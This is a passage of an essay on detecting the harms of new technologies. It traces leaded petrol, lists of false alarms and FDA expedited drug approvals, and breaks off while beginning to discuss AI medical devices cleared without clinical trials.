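The committee had seven months and relied on a study of 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers. Some had slight damage to their red blood cells but none of the outward signs of lead poisoning. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban at present. Even if all 252 had been breathing the fumes and none had fallen ill, the study could not, by the rule of three, have ruled out an illness rate of 1.2%, or more than a million people in a country of about 115 million. It also could not detect harm that takes years to appear.

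The committee members wrote that longer exposure might produce chronic disease, that widespread use might create conditions unlike those they had studied, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". They asked for long-term research at public expense. Sales resumed, and the Public Health Service never did the research.

### Robert Kehoe's hold on the research

For the next forty years nearly all the research on leaded petrol came from Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati. He was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, and he ran a laboratory that General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl had set up with a gift of $130,000. Kehoe taught that absorbing lead is natural, that the body can cope with it, that lead is harmless below a threshold, and that the public was far below it. He put the threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and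 60 for children.

Kehoe's basic mistake was to look for normal lead levels in people who were exposed to lead from human activity. He first compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that some lead was normal and could do little harm. Critics pointed out that both groups had breathed the fumes. Kehoe then went to a farming village outside Mexico City, far from industry, and found lead in the villagers' food, utensils and excreta. He took this as proof that lead in the body was natural, but the villagers were also taking in lead from things that humans had made or contaminated.

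In his writings on experts, Collingridge describes a general danger that a few researchers will come to dominate a field, with nobody in a position to correct them. Genus and Stirling call this the "Kehoe problem". It also exposes a weakness in the dilemma of control, which assumes that people learn about a technology's harms as they use it. Americans used leaded petrol for four decades and learned very little about its harms, because almost everyone collecting evidence worked for the companies that sold it.

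### What the outsiders found

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was working out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites when he found that lead from his surroundings kept contaminating his samples. He later measured lead in Greenland ice and in ancient human remains. His group concluded that people's bodies contained about 600 times as much lead as those of their pre-industrial ancestors. In 1965 he published a paper arguing that Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones.

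The journal had asked Kehoe to review the paper, and he recommended publishing it so that other scientists could demolish it. Patterson soon lost his research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, but his measurements held up.

Patterson had shown that the contamination was real, though not that it hurt anyone. Needleman, a psychiatrist, collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren, because teeth record past exposure better than blood does. In 1979 he and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth had IQs about five points lower on average. Poverty might have explained the link, since poor children could take in more lead and also do worse at school for other reasons. Needleman had allowed for social class, but a scientist working with the lead industry accused him of manipulating the data, which led to an inquiry,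 and a law firm that represented Ethyl later prompted a second. Both inquiries cleared him. A later combined analysis of seven studies that had followed children over time linked a rise in blood lead from under 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, far below Kehoe's threshold of 60, to a loss of six IQ points.

A five-point drop in IQ, which industry spokesmen called a small effect, might be small for a single child, but across a population it greatly changes the number of people with very low or very high scores. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70 and 2.3% above 130. If everyone lost five points, 4.8% would score below 70 and only 1.0% above 130.

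### Getting the lead out

By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained lead. The makers had worked to entrench it. Ethyl refused to supply wholesalers who cut prices or sold rival blends, and ended this policy only after losing a Supreme Court case in 1940. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered a competitor to stop telling customers that the fuel was dangerous.

A rule about other pollutants finally forced out leaded petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut three kinds of exhaust gas by 90%. General Motors planned to do so with catalytic converters, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also wrote rules to reduce lead on health grounds, because it feared somebody might invent a converter that tolerated lead. Ethyl and DuPont sued. They won in 1974 but lost on appeal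 in 1976, when the court held that the law allowed the agency to act before anyone had proved actual harm.

The companies had also exaggerated the cost of removing lead. In a 1973 advertisement, the industry claimed that this would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. Researchers who later studied Germany, which began limiting lead in 1972, found that the cost to the economy was insignificant. Leaded petrol was hard to remove mainly because powerful companies defended it. Old cars also slowed the change, and in 1985 leaded fuel still made up 40% of American petrol sales.

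Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. The share of children aged one to five with at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from 77.8% in the late 1970s to 4.4% by the early 1990s. Manufacturers were also taking lead out of food cans and house paint, so petrol does not account for the whole improvement, but blood lead also fell in other countries as they removed lead from petrol. The United States banned leaded fuel for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country where ordinary drivers could buy it, stopped selling it in July 2021.

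Lead's effects on a child's brain are mostly permanent, and the metal stays in city soil for centuries. The Nation (2000) estimated that leaded petrol exposed about 68 million young American children to toxic levels of lead between 1927 and 1987. Detecting the harm took 42 years from the first sale if counted to Patterson's paper, and 56 years if counted to Needleman's.

### Foreseen and discounted

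*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) contrasts the two years it took to put lead into petrol with the sixty it took to get it out. Clark, Henderson and Hamilton had described the harm, and the people in charge heard the warning and went ahead. A slower launch might therefore not have prevented it, because the argument against speed concerns harms that nobody knows about at launch.

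The warning was incomplete, though. Henderson expected slow poisoning with symptoms that doctors already recognised. As far as the record shows, nobody in 1925 predicted that children who seemed well would lose intelligence. In Parson's terms, this was a new mechanism of harm from a familiar substance. Even if the committee had spent five years examining adult drivers for weak muscles and discoloured gums, it would probably have missed the effect on children.

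The long-term research that the committee asked for would have had a better chance. A committee member estimated from the company's engine tests that traffic would put about 0.02 micrograms of lead into each cubic metre of air. In 1977 the air in Philadelphia contained 1.3 to 1.6 micrograms, at least 65 times as much. Traffic had grown enormously by then, but measurements every few years would have shown the level rising. The country could have monitored the air however quickly the fuel spread, provided that someone other than Ethyl was in charge of the monitoring.

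Henderson wanted the companies to prove the fuel safe before putting it on general sale. That requirement would almost certainly have kept it off the market, but motorists might not have lost much. Kovarik shows that General Motors had studied alcohol as an antiknock since 1916, and that a government report in the week before the conference listed two dozen countries that already blended alcohol with petrol. The price of alcohol was uncertain, as Midgley had once put alcohol made from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, while the Ford company told a committee member that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents. Benzene, another substitute, turned out to cause cancer.

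### Choosing cases with hindsight

Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official whom Ethyl secretly paid as a consultant, agreed in private that lead was a hazard. But he wrote that the case against it would apply equally to the "thousand and one other poisons and hazards" of modern life. His motive was bad, but the objection is fair, because officials in the 1920s had to decide which warnings to act on without the hindsight that lets a historian pick out leaded petrol.

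The best-known collection of such histories, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), is open to this objection. It covers 14 hazards, including asbestos, radiation and the gases that damage the ozone layer, and all of them were real. The editors asked the writer of each case when the first credible warning came and what the authorities did about it. In describing the second volume, published in 2013, the agency says the project illustrates how costly it can be to neglect the precautionary principle. Cases chosen for that purpose can teach readers a lot about how officials come to ignore true warnings, but they can't show how often warnings are true.

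The editors of the first volume invited industry representatives to send in examples of precaution that turned out to be unnecessary, but received none that they thought suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched for such examples themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of books critical of regulation. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence had shown with "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. The phrase comes from the UN climate panel's scale, where it means 67 to 95%. For each case they consulted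 international reviews first, then national ones, then individual studies.

| Hansen and Tickner's category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of both a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Uncertain or disputed evidence | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | People raised an alarm but regulators took no measures | The MMR vaccine and autism |
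| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The claim of safety covered one danger and ignored others | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Regulators acted and the risk was not real | Saccharin |

The most serious of the four false alarms began in January 1976, when a new strain of flu infected soldiers at an American army base and one of them died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had the injection, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the rate was several times higher among the vaccinated. The government stopped the programme and later paid $83 million in compensation.

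The other three did less damage. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, by a mechanism that scientists now think doesn't operate in people. American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after animal studies found adverse effects, and approved no new uses of food irradiation until the 1980s. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had extra maize planted in case southern corn leaf blight ruined the harvest again, but it did not.

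Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced. PreventionWeb, summarising the 2013 report, went further and used the count to support the claim that precaution is "nearly always beneficial".

The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of precaution, objected in a commentary on Cambridge Network's website that the definition leaves out every scare that did not lead to regulation, and that "high confidence" is the researchers' own judgement. It also thought it absurd to call the evidence on genetically modified crops unsettled. The commentary wrongly lists the MMR vaccine among the unsettled cases, but the vaccine's actual place in the table supports the group's point about regulation. British parents who believed the false claim that it causes autism stopped vaccinating their children, and the count ignores this because no regulator had acted.

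The critics are right that the definition makes false alarms rare, since nobody can fully prove a product safe. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not a cause of cancer. Under such a standard, many harmless products will stay unsettled for decades. The four false alarms are 5% of the 88 cases. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to involve harmless products that were regulated, the share would be 41%. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

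### What the count says about caution

The count does show that the critics' examples are unreliable. Hansen and Tickner judged that nearly a third of the cases the critics had called needless scares were real risks, including second-hand smoke and the destruction of the ozone layer.

It does not give the rate at which precaution goes wrong. To find that, researchers would need a list of precautionary decisions, or of warnings, chosen without regard to how they turned out. Mazur came closer to this in *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He judged 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, both true and false, with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. He then looked for features that people could have seen at the time, such as who raised the alarm and what biases they had.

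The count is also little help in judging the harm done by delay, because regulators held a product back in only one of the four false alarms, food irradiation. Saccharin stayed on sale with a warning label. The response to swine flu was a rapid release, in which the government gave a new vaccine to 40 million people within months and discovered a rare side effect afterwards. At least one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the epidemic appeared. According to the agency's 2001 report, the harm done by inaction is usually harder to see than the burden of prevention. That was true of leaded petrol. But when caution keeps a useful product off the market, the people it would have helped are just as hard to identify, and lists of false alarms seldom include them.

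How many false alarms are worth tolerating depends on what is at stake. If precaution costs $C$ and would prevent a harm of size $H$, and the warning has a probability $p$ of being true, then acting on it is worthwhile on average when

$$p > \frac{C}{H}.$$

According to Kovarik, the World Bank estimated in 1996 that removing lead from petrol saved more than ten times as much in health care as the switch cost. At that ratio, it would be worth acting on a warning that had only a one-in-ten chance of being true. Nobody had such a figure in 1925, but people did know that lead was a cumulative poison, that tetraethyl lead had just killed workers who made it, and that motorists in other countries were driving on alcohol blends.

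## Prescription drugs approved on faster schedules

Prescription drugs are a fairer sample for studying how often haste does harm than histories of well-known hazards, which people choose because of how they ended. The FDA publishes a record of every new drug it approves and the warnings it adds afterwards. Some drugs get through review in six months and others take years, so researchers can check whether the faster ones turned out to be more dangerous.

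Most of these studies find that drugs approved on less evidence, or just before a deadline, later receive more safety warnings. It is much harder to tell whether speed caused the difference and whether more patients were harmed.

### Collecting less evidence, or reading it faster

The FDA reviews companies' reports of their drug tests rather than testing drugs itself, as *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency doctors, explains. Companies usually test a drug on people in three phases. In phase 1 they give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2 they give it to up to several hundred patients to look for signs that it works and for common side effects. In phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, usually assigned at random.

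Regulators base drug approvals on what they call pivotal trials. According to The Hospitalist, most of these trials have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, a trial of that size can easily miss a harm that affects one patient in 400.

A drug can reach patients sooner if its maker collects less evidence or if officials review the evidence faster.

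The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992 for drugs that treat serious diseases. It lets companies start selling a drug with less evidence. A company may rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the result patients care about. For example, a cancer trial that measures whether tumours shrink can finish long before one that measures how long patients live. After approval, the company has to run further trials to confirm that the drug helps.

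Wallach, Ramachandran and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents*, examined 32 uses of drugs that received accelerated approval between 2009 and 2018. The pivotal trials had a median of 164 patients and took a median of 10 months to reach the main result. Finding no cases of a harm in 164 people does not rule out that it affects one in 55. The confirmatory trials were larger, with a median of 520 patients, but lasted only 17 months, and more than half again used a surrogate endpoint. Companies nevertheless had a median of 50 months after approval to report the results. Recruiting patients accounts for some of the extra time, though Wallach and colleagues could not measure how much.

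Before 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics had complained since the 1970s that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began paying fees that the agency could spend on more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. The usual limits became six months for priority drugs, which offer an important advance, and ten months for most others. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

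Shortening a drug's review does not change the size of its trials. With six more months, reviewers could check the data more closely and argue about the wording of the label, but they would still miss any harm too rare or too slow to appear in the trials. They might learn of such a harm if the drug was already on sale in another country. Delay protected Americans from thalidomide in this way. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data until reports of injured babies arrived from Europe, and the drug never reached the general American market.

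### Approvals just before a deadline

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if its maker withdrew it or the FDA gave it a boxed warning. A boxed warning is the agency's most prominent warning and is printed inside a black border on the label. The FDA requires one when plausible evidence links a drug to a serious danger, even without proof that the drug is the cause, according to *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings*.

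The first version of the study found severe problems with 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the rest. After FDA staff pointed out errors, Carpenter published new figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports them as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. The revised percentages amount to about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others. With so few, correcting a handful of entries was enough to reduce the difference between the groups from nearly fivefold to threefold.

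*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis over a longer period and proposed an explanation. Anyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, and Congress can quickly punish it by cutting its funds. The damage from a poor decision may take years to appear, if it appears at all. Officials therefore approve many drugs just before the deadline. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this most weakened the last steps of review, when officials settle the label and the plan for managing risks. The paper linked the later safety problems to tens of thousands of additional hospital admissions, adverse reactions and deaths, but noted that deadlines could still do more good than harm.

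Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the result in *Time Enough for Safety*. After correcting what they called clear errors in the data and adding factors that Carpenter and colleagues had left out, they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so he was defending his employer's record.

Their objection about missing factors is still a good one, because difficult applications are likely to use up the available time. Suppose one drug has excellent results and another has worrying liver tests. Reviewers approve the first early and argue about the second until the deadline. If the second drug later needs a boxed warning, its approval date will look like the cause, although the liver problem led to both the late approval and the warning. This is confounding, in which a third factor creates a misleading link between two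 others. Carpenter and colleagues tried to deal with it by matching similar drugs, but researchers can match drugs only on recorded information, which may not include how worried the reviewers were.

### Which drugs collected more warnings

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had been withdrawn for safety reasons or had received a new boxed warning or a safety communication (a public notice about a newly recognised risk). The median time from approval to the first of these events was 4.2 years.

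The researchers then estimated how the rate of events varied with the type of approval, adjusting for other characteristics of the drugs. A ratio above 1 means more events than among comparable drugs.

| Type of approval | Ratio of event rates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | 2.20 | 1.15 to 4.21 |
| Approval near the deadline | 1.90 | 1.19 to 3.05 |
| Review in under 200 days | 0.46 | 0.24 to 0.87 |

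The near-deadline result supports Carpenter's finding. Downing and colleagues did not reuse Carpenter's data, though the two studies cover some of the same years. But the drugs with the quickest reviews had less than half the usual rate of safety problems, which suggests that fast review is not dangerous in itself. Officials can probably approve a drug quickly when its evidence is clear, and such drugs probably also have fewer unexpected safety problems. A deadline could still do harm in difficult cases, where officials need the time most.

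Mostaghim, Gagne and Kesselheim (2017) made a closer comparison by matching similar drugs. Of the 382 drugs they took from between 1997 and 2016, 135 had gone through at least one of the FDA's expedited programmes. They matched 96 of these with drugs in the same therapeutic class that the FDA had approved by the ordinary route within three years, then counted changes to the safety sections of the labels. The expedited drugs averaged 0.94 changes a year and the matched drugs 0.68, a difference of about one change every four years. The ratio was 1.38, with a confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.52. For boxed warnings and contraindications, the two most serious kinds, it was 1.48. Hardly any of the changes to boxed warnings described a smaller risk than before.

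The matching rules out some simple explanations, such as expedited drugs being mostly cancer drugs and their partners mostly blood-pressure pills. But two drugs in the same class can still differ in how new their mechanism is, how sick their patients are and how many people take them.

The most recent count covers cancer drugs, which account for more than 80% of accelerated approvals. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) followed 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. By April 2025, 36 of them had been subject to at least one safety action, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. For 33 drugs, new entries were added under "warnings and precautions", an ordinary section of the label. Only six drugs received a new boxed warning, and companies withdrew two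 for safety reasons.

The share of affected drugs was 69% in the study by Mooghali and colleagues, against 32% in the earlier study by Downing and colleagues. This difference does not show that accelerated approval doubles the risk, because Mooghali and colleagues had no comparison group of cancer drugs with ordinary approval, and they counted routine warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not. Without those warnings, between 6 and 12 of the drugs were affected, or 12% to 23%, depending on how many had more than one kind of action. That range includes the 21% that Fricker, a reporter for the cancer news site ecancer, gives for cancer and blood drugs in the study by Downing and colleagues. The results depend heavily on what researchers count, but the overlap does not show that accelerated approval is harmless, because the two studies had different follow-up times.

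*Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers 214 orphan drugs, which are drugs for rare diseases. Of these, 84% had gone through an expedited programme.

| Study | Drugs | Events counted | Share with an event | Safety withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | 222 new drugs, 2001–2010 | Withdrawals, new boxed warnings, safety communications | 32.0% | 3 |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | The same, plus new ordinary warnings | 69.2% | 2 |
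| *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* | 214 orphan drugs, 1999–2018 | Any safety change to the label | 69.2% | 0 |

None of these studies counted deaths. New warnings range from advice to check a patient's blood pressure to notice that the drug has been killing people. Withdrawals are a better sign of serious harm, but too few drugs have been withdrawn to compare fast and slow approvals with confidence.

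### How people find out that a drug is harmful

Most newly approved drugs are still under study. The FDA approved 110 between 2009 and 2012, and companies had to do at least one further study on 97 of them, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. Regulators also learn of harm from spontaneous reports and insurance records, and each source tends to reveal different kinds of harm.

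Spontaneous reports are good for detecting rare and striking reactions, such as the clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. They often miss a drug that makes a common illness more common, because few people would suspect a drug when an elderly patient has a heart attack. The reports also leave out people who took the drug and stayed well, so they can't be used alone to calculate how often a reaction occurs.

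Serious harm from epoetin, a treatment for the anaemia that chemotherapy causes, was hard to attribute to the drug because doctors expect some patients with cancer to get worse and die. The clearest warning came 13 years after the FDA first approved epoetin, from a randomised breast cancer trial funded by Ortho Biotech, which sold the drug. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* reports that an independent safety committee stopped the trial after finding a signal of a higher risk of death and tumour growth. The trial could show this because it had a comparison group.

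Insurance records show who filled a prescription and who later went to hospital, so researchers can compare large groups without waiting for someone to suspect a drug. In 2005 David Graham of the FDA and colleagues used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health organisation, to study the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx. They found that serious heart disease was more common among its users than among people taking a rival painkiller, and estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 additional cases in the United States in its five years on the market. Its maker, Merck, had already withdrawn it in 2004 because of a randomised trial. A study of safety events would count this withdrawal once, although it matters more to public health than dozens of label changes.

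Comparisons based on insurance records can also be misleading, because doctors choose who gets which drug and the groups may differ in ways the records don't show. If doctors give a new drug mainly to patients who weren't helped by older drugs, it will appear more dangerous than it is.

### Looking harder finds more

A rising count of harms may only mean that people are reporting more of them. In Canada, reports of adverse drug reactions rose from 4,663 in 1998 to 41,923 in 2011, while retail prescriptions roughly doubled, according to *How safe are new drugs?*. Reports therefore rose from about 18 per million prescriptions to about 80, but medicines are unlikely to have become four times as dangerous in 13 years. The share of new drugs that companies eventually withdrew did not change between 1990 and 2009. The study suggests that monitoring may have improved while reviewers became less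 strict, so that the two changes cancelled out in the withdrawal figures. Its public data could not show whether this had happened.

The same difficulty affects the 52 cancer drugs. For 13 of them, the trials that the FDA required to confirm the benefit also had to examine safety. Twelve of these 13 (92.3%) later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39 (61.5%). Mooghali and colleagues think the required analyses may have helped people detect harm. If so, the other 39 drugs would be more worrying despite their lower rate of safety actions, because they may have undiscovered problems.

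Alternatively, the FDA may have required safety analyses for the drugs it was already worried about, and those drugs would have had more actions however hard anyone looked. The figures are consistent with both explanations, and each may be partly right. The groups are also small. A similar comparison gave 76% for drugs with separate safety study requirements and 50% for drugs without them, a gap that could well be due to chance.

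Another result from the same study makes it even clearer that warnings are a poor measure of danger. The FDA later gave ordinary approval to 33 of the 52 drugs for their original use, while 11 others came off the market for that use. New ordinary warnings appeared for 79% of the first group but only 27% of the second. This is probably because the makers of the first group completed larger trials and more patients took those drugs for longer, so doctors had more chances to notice side effects. The drugs that passed their later tests are unlikely to be the more harmful ones.

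However, more surveillance does not always produce new information. South Korea requires companies to monitor new medicines after approval. *Analysis of Mandatory Post-Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviews 24 such studies, several of which found nothing important that doctors did not already know. None compared patients taking the drug with similar patients who were not, so when 40% of patients in one study had some medical problem during the study, nobody could tell how many of those problems the drug had caused.

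### Separating speed from the illness

Regulators allow faster approval mainly for serious diseases, and the drugs for these diseases are often toxic. Sick patients and strong drugs may therefore explain the additional warnings, but drugs for more serious diseases do not always have higher event rates. Downing and colleagues found the highest rate for psychiatric drugs and the lowest for cancer and blood drugs. Cancer drugs often have severe warnings from the beginning, which leaves less to add, and doctors may mistake their side effects for symptoms of the disease. Adjusting for the type of disease may therefore raise or lower the apparent risk of accelerated approval.

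A drug's novelty is harder to adjust for. Of the 52 cancer drugs, 22 were the first of their kind. A drug that works in a new way is more likely to have unfamiliar side effects and to qualify for fast approval, so comparing it with an older type of drug will make fast approval look more harmful than it is.

Faster approval, though, should lead to some additional warnings almost by definition. If a drug damages the heart in one patient in 200, a company that tests it on 2,000 people will probably see about ten cases and mention the danger on the first label. A company that tests it on 164 people will probably see one case or none, and the warning will come later as a label change. The drug is equally toxic either way, but after the smaller trial, patients and doctors don't know about the danger until the label changes. Had they known, some patients would have refused the drug, and doctors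 could have monitored the hearts of the others. The harm from the delay depends on how long it lasts, how many people take the drug in that time, and whether the warning would have changed what they did.

*Expedited approval of cancer drugs without randomized controlled trials* (Shepshelovich and Amir, 2018) describes a study in which cancer drug uses approved without a randomised trial were more likely to need later label changes for common side effects than uses approved with one. A trial should catch common side effects, so this suggests that there was too little evidence at approval, although the drugs in the two groups may also have differed.

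*Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* (2026) avoids much of this problem by comparing each randomised trial's first published report with a later update, after researchers had followed the same patients for longer. The first reports systematically understated how much more toxic the new treatment was than the comparison treatment. Disease severity cannot easily explain this, because both reports rely on the same random assignment. The study recommends scheduling safety updates by the total amount of the drug patients have taken, not by the calendar, and giving more attention to delayed effects on hormones, the heart and the lungs.

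Compared with a count of label changes, this is better evidence that early approval gives people too favourable a view of a drug. It shows that harm becomes clearer over time, but it doesn't show that waiting would have been the right decision. A treatment with incomplete safety data may still be the best one available for a patient with a year to live.

### What earlier access is worth

In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues tried to compare the benefits and harms of the user-fee laws, which had brought drugs to market sooner. They estimated that the laws produced a gain equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They also estimated that drugs companies had submitted under the laws and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused a loss of at most 56,000 life-years.

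The comparison depends partly on how much of the harm a slower review would have prevented. If earlier access gains $G$ life-years, harmful drugs cost $L$, and a slower review would have prevented a share $q$ of that cost, then faster review is worthwhile when

$$G > qL.$$

Philipson and colleagues in effect set $q$ at 1, which assumes that a slower review would have kept every one of those drugs off the market. This assumption favors the critics of faster review, since some of the dangers had not appeared in any trial. For a harm that the trials could not reveal, $q$ is close to zero unless reports of it arrive from abroad.

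They were less cautious in estimating the benefit, $G$. They estimated the economic value of having the drugs on sale sooner, at $14 billion to $31 billion, and converted it into life-years at about $100,000 each, instead of counting patients who lived longer. Between $7 billion and $11 billion of that value went to the drug companies. Counting only the gain to consumers reduces the benefit to between 70,000 and 200,000 life-years. That still exceeds the estimated harm of 56,000 life-years, but only by a small margin at the lower end. The harm estimate also leaves out drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings.

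The estimate of benefit also assumes that the drugs were worth roughly what people would pay for them. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this for some newer drugs. Fewer than a third of the new cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2023 had evidence that patients lived longer. The FDA approved most of them based on surrogate endpoints, although only 29% of the approvals were accelerated. About a quarter of the cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020 later turned out not to work.

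In 2008 the FDA granted accelerated approval to bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, for advanced breast cancer, because it had a modest effect on tumour growth. The next trial did not show that women lived longer, and some patients suffered life-threatening side effects. The agency revoked that approval in 2011. The FDA also granted accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011, but did not withdraw it until 2023, after a confirmatory trial found no meaningful benefit. Wang and colleagues explain that withdrawal can be slow because regulators have to follow a legal procedure, companies dispute the results, and patients and doctors may believe that a drug is helping them.

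These two drugs show that fast approval can do harm that doesn't appear in counts of safety warnings. A drug with mild side effects still harms people if it doesn't work and they take it instead of something better. Officials can stop sales of a pill far more easily than they could replace a country's petrol, but a drug can still be hard to withdraw because its users believe in it and its maker has the right to appeal.

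### Speeding up the trials themselves

Some programmes may save time without giving up much evidence. Since 2012 the FDA has been able to designate a drug a breakthrough therapy if early results suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatments. Senior officials then advise its maker more often, including on how to design efficient trials. Amitabh Chandra, Jennifer Kao, Kathleen Miller and Ariel Stern found that the designation shortened the later stages of clinical development by nearly a quarter, and they did not detect more safety problems after approval.

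Much of the time a company spends developing a drug produces no knowledge. The company may be waiting for a meeting, or running a trial whose design the regulator later rejects. Removing such delays would not make a drug less safe. *The Potential Benefit of Expedited Development and Approval Programs in Precision Medicine* cites work by Huang and colleagues, in which expedited cancer drugs reached approval sooner and were about as effective as others.

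The safety result is weaker than the result about time. Serious events are rare and take years to appear, so a study can easily fail to detect a moderate increase. Officials also choose breakthrough drugs for their promising early results, so these drugs may be better than average to begin with. Still, helping companies plan good trials is different from letting them skip trials, so the evidence against accelerated approval does not automatically apply to the breakthrough programme.

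### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced "national priority vouchers", which were meant to cut drug reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, offered them for drugs that served aims such as meeting a large medical need, lowering prices or moving production to the United States. The legal standards for approval stayed the same, according to McGovern (2026) in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. Officials would review parts of an application as they arrived, then discuss it in a council with senior leaders.

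Critics doubted that officials could review the drugs properly in the time allowed. RAPS's *DIA*, a conference report from a society of regulatory professionals, quotes Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, who called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". Others suspected that companies were getting vouchers as a reward for meeting President Trump's demands, such as those on prices. If so, officials were not choosing drugs solely by how urgently patients needed them.

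By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs that received them. Several approvals came at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. McGovern relays a Reuters report that the FDA had shelved the programme after Makary left in May, but the health department said the programme was still running. The agency had awarded no new vouchers since he left, and its career scientists had taken back control of the timetable for the remaining drugs.

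It is far too early to say whether these reviews missed anything. In the study by Downing and colleagues, half of the first safety events came more than four years after approval. Twelve drugs is also a very small sample. At the 32% rate in that study, about four of them would have a safety event over the next decade even if the quick reviews made no difference, and there would be about a 15% chance of six or more.

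The drugs also differ greatly in how many people will take them. One is a gene therapy for an inherited form of deafness. Others are pills for obesity and high cholesterol, which millions of people may take for years. An error in the label of such a pill would reach many more patients, most of whom would have lost little by waiting eight months. But if somebody is checking insurance records, they would find a common side effect of the pills much sooner than one of the gene therapy.

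## AI medical devices cleared without clinical trials

In the United States, a new drug needs at least one trial in patients before it goes on sale, but most medical devices do not. This includes most devices that use AI, such as programs that check scans for signs of disease. Some makers test their AI devices on patients or patient records anyway, so researchers can compare tested and untested products that reached the market by the same route.

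### Clearance by resemblance

The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes three main routes to market, which date back to a 1976 law. The maker of a high-risk device must show independently that it is safe and effective. A low- or moderate-risk device that resembles nothing on sale goes through the De Novo process. If a similar product is already on sale, the maker can use the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, and show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, called the predicate.

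The FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions* (2023), a draft guidance, explains what this means. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the device must be as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests can often settle this, and the law then discourages the agency from asking for more. The draft lists four situations in which it may need clinical data:

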